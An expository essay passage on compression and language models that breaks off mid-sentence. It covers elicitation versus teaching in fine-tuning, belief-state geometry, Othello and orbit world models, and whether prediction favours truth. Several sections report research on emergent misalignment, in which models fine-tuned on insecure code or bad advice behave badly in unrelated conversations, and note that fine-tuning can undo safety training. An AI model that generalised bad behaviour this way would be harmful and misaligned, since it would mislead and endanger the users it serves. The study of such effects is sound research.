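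The best evidence comes from an intervention. When the experimenters first taught models multiplication in operator notation, a related task switched from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This shows that prior knowledge causes the difference between the two patterns, which a comparison of unrelated tasks could not establish.

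Methods that train only a small set of parameters fell behind full fine-tuning beyond a certain number of bits per trained parameter. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation but more than 1 bit for teaching. If it depended only on how much a parameter can store, it should be the same for both. Donoway and colleagues leave its theoretical basis as an open question.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures more directly how small a change a pretrained model may need. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Someone who already has the pretrained model can reconstruct a version with 100 trained parameters from 1,600 bits, at 16 bits per parameter, plus a short seed that determines which parameters to change.

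All these quantities concern performance on a task that resembles the training data. We cannot use them to predict what else a small change in the model will affect.

### Why narrow training can have broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code misbehaved in unrelated conversations. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

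A dataset of bad medical advice fits at least two rules. The narrow one is to give bad advice about medicine, and the general one is to behave badly on any subject. The narrow rule is longer in English because it adds a condition. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is also easier to induce in language models than narrow misalignment. On their account, the general solution is more stable and more efficient, in that it reaches a lower loss for a parameter change of a given size.

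If this is right, it supports the idea that networks favor simple solutions but undermines the use of that idea in the argument for trustworthy AI. The simple rule carried over to unfamiliar situations and produced bad behavior there.

### Is a small parameter change a short description?

The size of a parameter change, usually its norm (the square root of the sum of squares), is not a description length in the strict sense, because it does not specify a code. To get a number of bits from the norm, one has to choose how finely to round the parameters and which changes to expect. Suppose there are $d$ parameters, each rounded to steps of $\varepsilon$, and the code expects changes to follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$. A change $v$ then takes about

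$$d\,\log_2\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}$$

bits. Under this code, a smaller norm does mean a shorter description. But the difference between changes of norm 1 and norm 2 is 216 bits if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and about 21,600 bits if it is 0.01.

The norm also depends on how the change is parameterized. A low-rank adapter, a common tool for fine-tuning, adds the product of two small matrices to a matrix in the network. Doubling one of the small matrices and halving the other leaves the model's behavior unchanged but usually alters the norm of the trained parameters. Measuring the norm of the product avoids this particular problem.

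Loss efficiency is even further from a code length, because it compares the loss with the norm, while a two-part code adds the bits for the change to the bits for the data. Still, if two solutions have the same norm and tolerate the same rounding, the one with the lower loss has the shorter total length under the code above.

Stability is more closely related to the number of bits than either measure is. If a solution still works when every parameter is rounded twice as coarsely, the code saves one bit per parameter. For a million trained parameters, this saves a million bits, far more than the smaller norm saves in the example. A strict test of the description-length explanation would encode the narrow and the general change with the same code, chosen beforehand, and round each as coarsely as possible while it still works.

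### Misalignment fades with distance

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) question how broadly the general solution applies. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families on the usual datasets, giving 12 combinations of model and data. They then gave each model 822 prompts that came from real conversations and allowed a harmful answer, and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil the answers were.

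They also measured how far each prompt lay from the fine-tuning data by comparing its activations in a middle layer of the original model with the average for the fine-tuning prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. In the original models the correlation was only −0.07.

Single answers are harder to predict than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. It was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the noise. It also comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, though the relationship appeared in many other layers.

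The format of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets. The rule "give bad advice" is equally short in both formats to a person reading the data, so if description length explains the difference, the length must depend on how the model encodes the rule.

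The paper contests a 2025 claim by Soligo and colleagues that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same internal direction. A direction is a pattern of activation that researchers can add or remove to make bad behavior more or less common. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

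These results are compatible with the claim that a general solution has a shorter description than a narrow one, because the general solution can differ between datasets. But if fine-tuning taught the rule "behave badly everywhere", distance should make little difference. The results suggest that the models learned something between a narrow and a fully general solution, with effects that spread to prompts the original model represents similarly to the training data. Comparing only those two solutions leaves out this possibility.

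### What the theories predicted in advance

Researchers knew that fine-tuning could undo safety training before Ji and colleagues explained it with compression. Their theory's distinctive prediction is that the effect on each dataset is inversely proportional to its size. Their experiments measured sentiment and safety instead of compression rates, so they did not test this prediction. Models rebounded faster after more pretraining, which agrees with the theory's general idea, but the theorem does not predict how fast the rebound should be.

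Donoway and colleagues derive the patterns for eliciting and teaching from theory, but they also say that the companion experiments "motivated and validated" the theory, so the derivations at least partly explain results that were already known. The thresholds in bits per parameter came entirely from the data. Teaching multiplication first is the most demanding test, because the theory implies which way the pattern should move and the experimenters changed the cause themselves.

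Nobody predicted emergent misalignment from description length. The explanation that general solutions have shorter descriptions came after the discovery. Li and colleagues can calculate their distance measure before fine-tuning because it uses only the original model and the fine-tuning data, but they chose the best layer after seeing the results. They also fitted a more detailed predictor to the misalignment scores on their 822 prompts and tested it on prompts with paraphrases or random additions. It predicted the resulting changes in misalignment reasonably well, but simple distance did not.

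## Whether good compression requires a model of the world

The fifth premise is that the regularities a good compressor has found amount to a model of the world. Ilya Sutskever argues for it with the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective naming the murderer. To predict the name, he says, a system has to have understood the plot, the clues and the characters' motives.

However, the murderer's name takes up very few bits. With eight suspects, giving each an equal probability encodes the name in 3 bits. A predictor that has learned only that authors avoid the obvious suspect might give the right name a probability of 1/3 and encode it in 1.6 bits, without understanding the plot. At 0.75 bits per character, a novel of 450,000 characters compresses to about 340,000 bits, so solving the murder shortens the file by less than a thousandth of a percent. A predictor can therefore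 achieve a good average loss without predicting the name as well as possible, which may require understanding the plot.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call this type of intuition "natural, but not formal" in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. To find out what can be proved, they use computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems.

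### What an optimal predictor has to remember

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories $h$ and $h'$ in the same class if they give every possible future the same probability:

$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h').$$

They call these classes the causal states of the process. If an optimal predictor reads one symbol at a time and carries only an internal memory forward, that memory must differ between any two causal states. Two histories in different causal states give different probabilities to some future. The probability of a future is a product of next-symbol probabilities, so after some continuation the two histories must imply different probabilities for the next symbol. A predictor with the same memory after both histories would still have the same memory after that continuation, and would make the same prediction.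 That prediction would be wrong in at least one of the cases, and wrong probabilities lengthen the code.

The predictor needs only the causal state, because once that is known, the rest of the past is irrelevant to the future. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, by Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, shows that a memory gives the right probabilities for the whole future if it gives the right probabilities for the next symbol and if the old memory and the new symbol together determine the new memory. This matters for language models because training on the next symbol alone can force a system to keep information about symbols far in the future.

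If the source has hidden states, a predictor can track a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. Write the belief state as a row of probabilities $\eta$, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the table of probabilities that the source emits $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. After the symbol $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

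where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

The proof does not fully cover transformers, because a transformer can access every earlier token in its context and so could recompute what it needs at each position instead of carrying it forward. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim that transformers track belief states as a hypothesis to test.

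### The even process

A standard example is the even process, in which 1s come only in runs of even length, separated by 0s. It has two hidden states:

| State | Symbol | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 1/2 | Even |
| Even | 1 | 1/2 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | 1 | Even |

After 01, the next symbol must be a 1, since the run has to reach an even length. After 011, it could be either. But if a predictor sees only the last ten symbols and all of them are 1s, it can't tell whether the run's length so far is even or odd, because the window doesn't show where the run began. A longer window has the same problem with a longer run. As Barnett and Crutchfield note in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), no finite Markov chain can represent this process, but a machine with two states can. The machine needs only one bit of memory, which flips at every 1 and resets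 to "even" at every 0.

Someone who starts watching partway through a run doesn't know the parity. The source spends two-thirds of its time in the even state, so the observer's initial belief state is 2/3 even and 1/3 odd. A 1 changes this to 1/2 and 1/2, another 1 changes it back, and the first 0 reveals the parity. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) therefore gives the observer of this process two temporary states as well as the two permanent ones.

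The optimal code, which tracks parity, uses 2/3 of a bit per symbol on average, because the next symbol is a coin toss in the even state and certain in the odd one. A predictor with a ten-symbol window does worse only when all ten symbols are 1s, which happens at one position in 32. At those positions it uses 0.92 bits on average instead of 0.67, so overall it uses 0.008 bits per symbol (1.2%) more than the optimal code. Every two symbols added to the window halve this excess, which falls to 0.04% at twenty symbols.

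The theorem therefore applies to optimal predictors, but a predictor can come extremely close to the optimum without tracking the one bit that defines the process. The omission affects its predictions when a run of 1s is longer than its window, which is rare in the data.

### One coin or two

Even an optimal predictor also need not represent every detail of the process that produced its data. Suppose one source tosses a fair coin for each symbol and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Another source tosses two fair coins for each symbol and writes 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Both sources give every string of $n$ symbols the same probability, $2^{-n}$, so no compressor can tell them apart, however much data it has.

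Each source has a single causal state, because nothing in the past helps predict the future. An optimal predictor of the two-coin source doesn't need to represent any coins. It also can't tell from the data whether the first coin landed heads, since after a 1, "heads and tails" is as likely as "tails and heads". Yet the sources are physically different. If one coin is glued down with heads showing, the one-coin source writes 1 forever, while the two-coin source stays random.

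The observations determine the state needed for prediction, and the mechanism behind them matters only through the probabilities it assigns to them. The name "causal state" is therefore slightly misleading. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same process, and they expect a trained network to represent the smallest one.

The smallest model that predicts data well can be very different from the process that produced the data. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on sequences whose most compact description uses the mathematics of quantum states. The networks' activations matched that description much better than a classical approximation. But the mathematics only summarizes the probabilities of the symbols, so finding it in a network is not evidence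 that a quantum device produced the sequences.

Hiding part of the data also changes the state a predictor must track. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of agents that respond to each other's symbols. An observer who sees both agents' symbols can predict them with 8 numbers, but one who sees only one agent's symbols needs about 22 for the same agents, because it can't track its uncertainty about one agent separately from its uncertainty about the other. Transformers trained on the partial record also used more dimensions, an average of 27 compared with 16 for those trained on the full record.

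### Belief states inside trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested their hypothesis on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one hidden state, and the possible belief states form a fractal. After training a transformer on Mess3 sequences, they fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the correct belief states, and the map reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

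In Mess3, different belief states give different probabilities for the next symbol, so the network might have been representing only those probabilities. The experimenters therefore used another source, which produces two random bits, then their exclusive or, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between the network's representations tracked distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. The network therefore represented information that it did not need to predict the next symbol. This information was spread over several layers, and the map worked only when it took all of them together as input.

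A linear map shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Ehrlich and colleagues trained a transformer on two interacting agents and read off its beliefs about each one with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implies. The intervention worked less well for some of the other processes they tried.

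A network can reach low loss without representing beliefs in this form. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states. Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, found something similar in trained networks. They used random grid walks that had to end at fixed points after 20 steps, so the best prediction depends on the walker's position and the time left. Transformers first computed position and time explicitly, then converted them into probabilities for the next step. Recurrent networks reached the same optimal loss without this separate stage.

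Training can favour a simpler model of the world than the data support. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token combined the outputs of five independent sources, though nothing in the token revealed this. A joint belief state for all five needs 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each need only 10 in total. The network used about 11. The experimenters then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five sources depend on one another, so tracking them separately gives worse predictions. The networks still used roughly 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, and used more only later, as training continued to lower the loss.

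All these networks are small, and the experimenters knew the right belief states in advance. The 2024 experiments used sources with three to five hidden states. A complete belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than any network has, so a language model could represent it only in compressed form, and nobody knows what that form would leave out.

### The Othello board

The best-known evidence for world models in transformers comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a row of the opponent's discs trapped between two of the player's own changes colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called OthelloGPT to predict the next move from the list of moves so far, with no board as input. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the network has 8 layers and 25.3 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal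 moves.

The experimenters then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. Nonlinear probes were very accurate. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, changing the activations so that the probe read a different board made the network predict moves that were legal on that board. However, a nonlinear probe might be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt by showing that linear probes also work if they label discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

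Later work has qualified the result. A probe can get many squares right using only who placed a disc there, without tracking any changes of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used this as a baseline and found that a nonlinear black-and-white probe with an accuracy of 0.89 closed only 45% of the gap between the baseline and the maximum score. The evidence is stronger when the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

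Although OthelloGPT represents the whole board, it represents some squares better than others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that probes are more accurate on squares that affect which moves are legal next. Squares that don't affect the next move get no direct training signal at that position. They still get an indirect one, because later positions can use what the network computed at this one, and because the same parameters serve positions where those squares do matter.

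### What networks do with a new task

Probes can show that a network represents the board, but the network may not draw on it when it learns something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised the inductive-bias probe to test this. A proposed world model assigns a state to every input, such as a board position to every list of moves. The probe then works as follows:

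1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small set of inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.

If the network generalizes by state, two inputs that share a state should get the same prediction, and inputs with different states should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues score each tendency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

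On Othello, a pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining also lowered the scores of the other four architectures tested for telling boards apart, though it raised their scores for treating equal boards alike.

The reason seems to be that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. The fine-tuned networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label when both allowed the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. This fits what Rofin and colleagues found about the training signal. The gap in the proof about memory also matters here, because a transformer that can reread the whole game doesn't need to distinguish two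 boards until their legal moves differ.

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, 20 billion tokens in all. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and didn't include distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the search found Newton's law every time.

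This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the transformer. A heavier planet feels more force but also takes more force to accelerate, so its mass hardly affects its path. The positions therefore reveal little about the size of the force, much as the output of the two-coin source reveals nothing about either coin. But that can't easily explain why the transformer also predicted forces badly in our own solar system, where fine-tuning had included 1% of the true values.

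### Recovering Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the data were presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins are next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a network that can't measure distances can't compute an inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues made three changes:

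- They gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers.
- They added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors in its own predictions would not build up.
- They varied how many past positions it could see.

The last change determined what the network represented. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes for the force on the planet and for the shape of its elliptical orbit.

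| Positions visible | Force | Ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

With two positions, the network has little choice but to compute the force. For short time steps $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The network already has the first two terms and must supply the third. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and this works better because it averages out the noise.

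So transformers can learn to represent forces, but Liu and colleagues got this result by withholding data that would have improved the predictions. Optimising for prediction favoured the ellipse over forces. Their task was also easier than the original, with a single planet, a sun of constant mass and a fixed time step. They looked for forces with linear probes, so we don't know how their networks would do on an inductive-bias probe.

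In this setting the data can't favour Newton over Kepler. A planet's position and velocity determine its elliptical orbit and its place on that orbit, and vice versa, so both descriptions pick out the same causal states. Their predictions would differ if there were a second star, because the orbits would no longer be ellipses, while the inverse-square law would still hold for each star.

### More structure than the source, or less

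The theorems about optimal prediction also ignore computing time. A predictor with limited time may need structure that appears nowhere in the source. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A predictor with unlimited time would apply these rules at every step. A predictor that must predict the grid 1,000 steps ahead with only a few operations is helped by knowing about gliders, which are patterns of five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps. After 1,000 steps, a glider in open space will have moved 250 cells, which the predictor can work out with one division instead of 1,000 updates of the grid.

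Gliders are not part of the rules, so a predictor that represents gliders and other moving patterns may contain much more than the program that generated its data. We would expect probes to find each glider's position and direction, and removing a glider from the activations should remove it from the predicted grid. But representing gliders is different from representing the rules. If someone changed the rules so that live cells needed exactly three live neighbours to survive, a predictor that relied on gliders would still predict that they move across the grid as before.

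With limited time and data, a predictor may also learn less structure than the source has, ending up with a patchwork of heuristics, each accurate for some of the data, instead of one law. Vafa and colleagues cite studies that found such "bags of heuristics" in networks trained on Othello and on arithmetic. A patchwork can compress well, since each heuristic only has to save more bits than it takes to describe. A transformer's fixed number of layers may also be too few to run the general method.

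A patchwork may be hard to notice on new data from the same source. It should produce errors concentrated on unusual combinations of features, different formulas for different samples of the same quantity, and, after fine-tuning, different predictions for inputs with the same underlying state. The orbit transformer showed the second of these signs. For the even process, a run of several hundred 1s would be a similar test, because a predictor that tracks parity would stay exact and one with a fixed window would not.

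## Whether compression favours true statements over false ones

The sixth premise is that a system with a true model of the world says true things and reports what it represents to be the case. Description length gives a direct argument for the first half, about truth. The right answers to a set of questions often come from a single rule, so they take fewer bits to describe than wrong answers, which can be wrong in many ways.

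Suppose a text contains 10,000 multiplication problems, each worked once correctly and once with an error. A short program for multiplication, perhaps 500 bits long, generates all the correct answers. If each error could have taken 12 equally likely forms, recording which one occurred takes $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits per problem, or about 36,000 bits in total, roughly 70 times the length of the program.

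The argument fails if all the wrong answers come from one mistaken rule, such as omitting the carry. A program that omits the carry is about as short as one that carries correctly, so the false answers would also take about 500 bits. Description length gives no reason to prefer the truth to a coherent error like this.

Scattered errors still pose a difficulty, because the compressor has to encode the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Half of the answers in this text are wrong, so the code must also specify whether each answer is right or wrong. This takes 1 bit per answer if the predictor gives each kind a probability of 50%. A predictor that gave right answers a probability of 90% would need 1.74 bits on average. The best predictor of this text therefore gives right answers a probability equal to their frequency, however short the rule that generates them.

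A real network might still favour the truth if it lacks the capacity or the training to store thousands of unrelated errors, but experiments would have to show whether it does.

### Training on contradictory answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the errors were random, averaging 12 possible wrong solutions per problem. In the other, all the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab + c$.

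The main measure is the right answer's share of the probability:

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w},$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution, and $w$ is the total it gives to all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%, whatever the number of possible errors.

The table shows this share as a percentage, along with two measures that use only the one wrong solution that appeared in training. The last column includes only problems whose right and wrong solutions are the same length, because shorter strings tend to get more probability.

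| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Share against the one error in training | Pairs in which the right answer wins | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 49.3 |

At 86 million parameters, the right answer gains 9 percentage points against random errors and nothing against coherent ones. A second set of problems, where each problem appeared with only one answer, gave almost the same result at this size, with 59.4% against random errors and 49.7% against coherent ones.

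The low shares for small models do not mean that they prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on similar problems without errors, the right answer's share was only 64.1%, because the model spread probability over wrong answers that were not in its training data. This effect could hide a weak preference for the truth in small models.

The preference at 86 million parameters makes the model compress its training text slightly less well. With a share of 59%, encoding whether an answer is right or wrong takes at least 1.02 bits, compared with 1 bit at 50%. If the network could be trained to the lowest possible loss on this text, the preference would disappear.

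### How comparing pairs inflated the effect

Studies of contradictory training data usually compare the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. By this measure, a model with 86 million parameters favours the right answer 87.4% of the time, which looks like a strong preference for truth.

But a model can also win such comparisons when it gives the right answer no more probability than all the wrong answers combined. Suppose it gives the right answer 50% and divides the other 50% equally among 12 wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 4.2%, so the right answer wins every comparison, with 50/54.2, or 92%, of the probability shared by the pair.

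This artefact undermined the paper's original claim that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system. One experiment supporting the claim used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Recording which rule was used takes extra bits, so the preference for truth should have grown with the number of rules. The right answer was more probable than the false one in 47% of pairs with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten, but its share of the probability in the same models was 47.9%, 47.8% and 38.7%. The pairwise figures rose only because the extra rules split the false answers' probability into smaller pieces.

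The other experiment, which Krestnikov calls a ladder, lengthened a single false rule. The rule added a number from a table to the first product in each problem, and the table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share against the one error in training rose from 55.6% with one entry to 71.8% with 64. Against all the errors the table could produce, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Models that had not learned the longer tables spread probability over many entries, which left less for any single error and so raised the right answer's share in the first comparison. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they established.

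The ladder's first rung is an exception. With one entry in the table, the rule always adds the same number, so the error is coherent and each problem has only one wrong answer. Yet models of every size favoured the right answer, with its share between 55.6% and 63.0%. The rule spoils only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, which may matter, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. So models can favour the truth even over a coherent error, and it is unclear which other properties of a false rule matter.

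Splitting probability among different false answers makes it a misleading measure of preference for the truth, but it does help a model give true answers. The true answer can be the most likely one even when its probability is half or less. Choosing the most likely answer, models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of new problems when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with coherent errors.

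### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov then varied how predictable the errors were. The false answer again came from adding a number from a ten-entry table, but now the last digit of a number in the problem determined which entry to use, so a model could learn the pattern. The experiment used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. In the version with a single false rule, each problem had only one possible error. For the other versions, Krestnikov counted the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem.

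| How the training text chose its errors | Right answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| By the sum of two or three digits | 47.6–49.2% |

This partly fits the description-length argument. Random errors take extra bits to encode because nothing in the problem predicts them. Errors that follow a learnable pattern don't need those extra bits, so compression no longer favours the truth over them.

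However, a share of 43% doesn't show that the models favoured the false pattern. At 474 million parameters, they assigned about 43% of the probability to the right answer, roughly 24% to the false answer that followed the pattern, and the rest to other errors. They may simply have been less certain of the arithmetic. The two groups of models also trained on different problems, so they may not have been equally competent.

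Frequency mattered much more than any of these differences. When coherent errors made up 60% of the training answers, a small model assigned the false answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs. When they made up 80%, it did so in 90%. The splitting artefact does not affect these figures because each problem had only one false answer. Frequent random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every right answer, a model with 86 million parameters still assigned the right answer 36% of the probability, well above its 20% frequency in the training data.

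The result for coherent errors also held on ordinary text. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and mixed these paragraphs with unaltered ones. The models preferred the original version of a new paragraph only 46% to 49% of the time.

A defender of the argument can reply that real falsehoods are rarely so isolated from other facts. Someone who claims the Earth is flat has to explain flight times, eclipses and time zones, and every excuse makes the description longer. One of Krestnikov's experiments offers some support. When problems with coherent errors also included checks that linked them to other kinds of problem, the share of pairs won by the right answer rose from 47% to 71% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51% to 60% at 86 million. This version of the experiment has only pairwise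 results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Even so, such checks help only if they appear in the text. If a forum's members never discuss eclipses, they don't have to explain them, and if they do offer an excuse, the predictor has to predict that excuse.

### When keeping track of truth saves bits

Representing which statements are true can also improve prediction, even on text full of falsehoods. After a false claim, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, the next claim on the page is more likely to be false too. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis and calculate how much using this pattern can improve prediction.

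In their model, each text makes two statements, such as the capital of one country and then the capital of another. With probability $\rho$ both are true. Otherwise each statement names one of $A$ possible answers at random. Consider a predictor that has memorized all the true answers and has to predict the second one:

- If it ignores whether the text is truthful, it gives the true answer a probability of $\alpha = \rho + (1-\rho)/A$ and each other answer $\beta = (1-\rho)/A$. Its average loss is $-\alpha\log_2\alpha - (A-1)\beta\log_2\beta$.
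- If it knows whether the text is truthful, it loses nothing on true texts and $\log_2 A$ bits on random ones, an average of $(1-\rho)\log_2 A$.

As $A$ grows, the difference approaches

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

This is the number of bits needed to specify whether a statement is true. A predictor that ignores the connection between statements has to use that many bits again for each one. For $\rho = 0.8$, one bit of internal memory saves up to 0.72 bits on every later statement.

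The saving is smaller when there are few possible answers. With two possible answers, knowing whether the text is truthful saves 0.27 bits at $\rho = 0.8$. A predictor that must infer this from the first statement saves only 0.09 bits, because a random answer is true half the time.

To see whether falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the labelled events were false. If false events occurred independently, two events from the same article would both be false with probability 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

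This only weakly supports the hypothesis. If we treat the figures as probabilities for a random pair of events, knowing the label of one saves only about 0.0003 bits in predicting the other. Labels of this kind also record whether a text presents an event as having happened. In the sentence "the bridge did not collapse", the collapse is labelled certainly false, although the sentence may be true. So the figures may partly reflect clustering of denials rather than of false claims.

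When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial texts of this kind, it learned in two phases. With $\rho = 0.99$ and 512 possible answers, it memorized the true answers within 1,000 batches, and at that point it predicted the true answer with near certainty even after a false statement. Its activations began to separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time it became less confident of the true answer after a false statement. This order makes sense in terms of code length, because memorizing an answer saves 9 bits whenever the text is truthful, while tracking truthfulness saves at most 0.08 bits per text on average.

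The network distinguishes true statements from false ones by comparing the answer in the text with the one it has memorized. If they match, parts of the two representations cancel, leaving a smaller vector. A normalization step then rescales the vector to a standard length, which amplifies the next prediction. The network therefore predicts the second answer more confidently after a true statement.

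There are two reasons not to take this as evidence that predictors favour truth. First, "true" in these experiments means frequent in training, since the network has no other way to identify the right answer. In a corpus dominated by flat-earth forums, the claim that the earth is flat would count as true. Second, the saving comes from predicting falsehoods better, so a model that tracks truth in order to predict text will continue a false text with more falsehoods. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual sentence, Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending about 4.5 times less probability than it did after true sentences.

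### Why a calibrated predictor invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor produces falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no rule can predict. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

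Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. The argument goes as follows:

1. Remove one birthday statement at random. The chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that birthday is 20%, because this happens exactly when it appeared once. So about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source would be about birthdays missing from the training text. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.
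2. A predictor that only repeated birthdays it had seen would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. Those birthdays would make up 100% of its output and only about 80% of new text.
3. A calibrated predictor therefore gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. It can't know which dates are right, so it spreads this probability over all 365, and nearly all of the resulting statements are false.

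The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can therefore be used to estimate how many are missing from it. The model may reproduce the facts that appear once accurately and still generate false statements about the missing ones.

With probability at least 99%, the error rate on such questions satisfies

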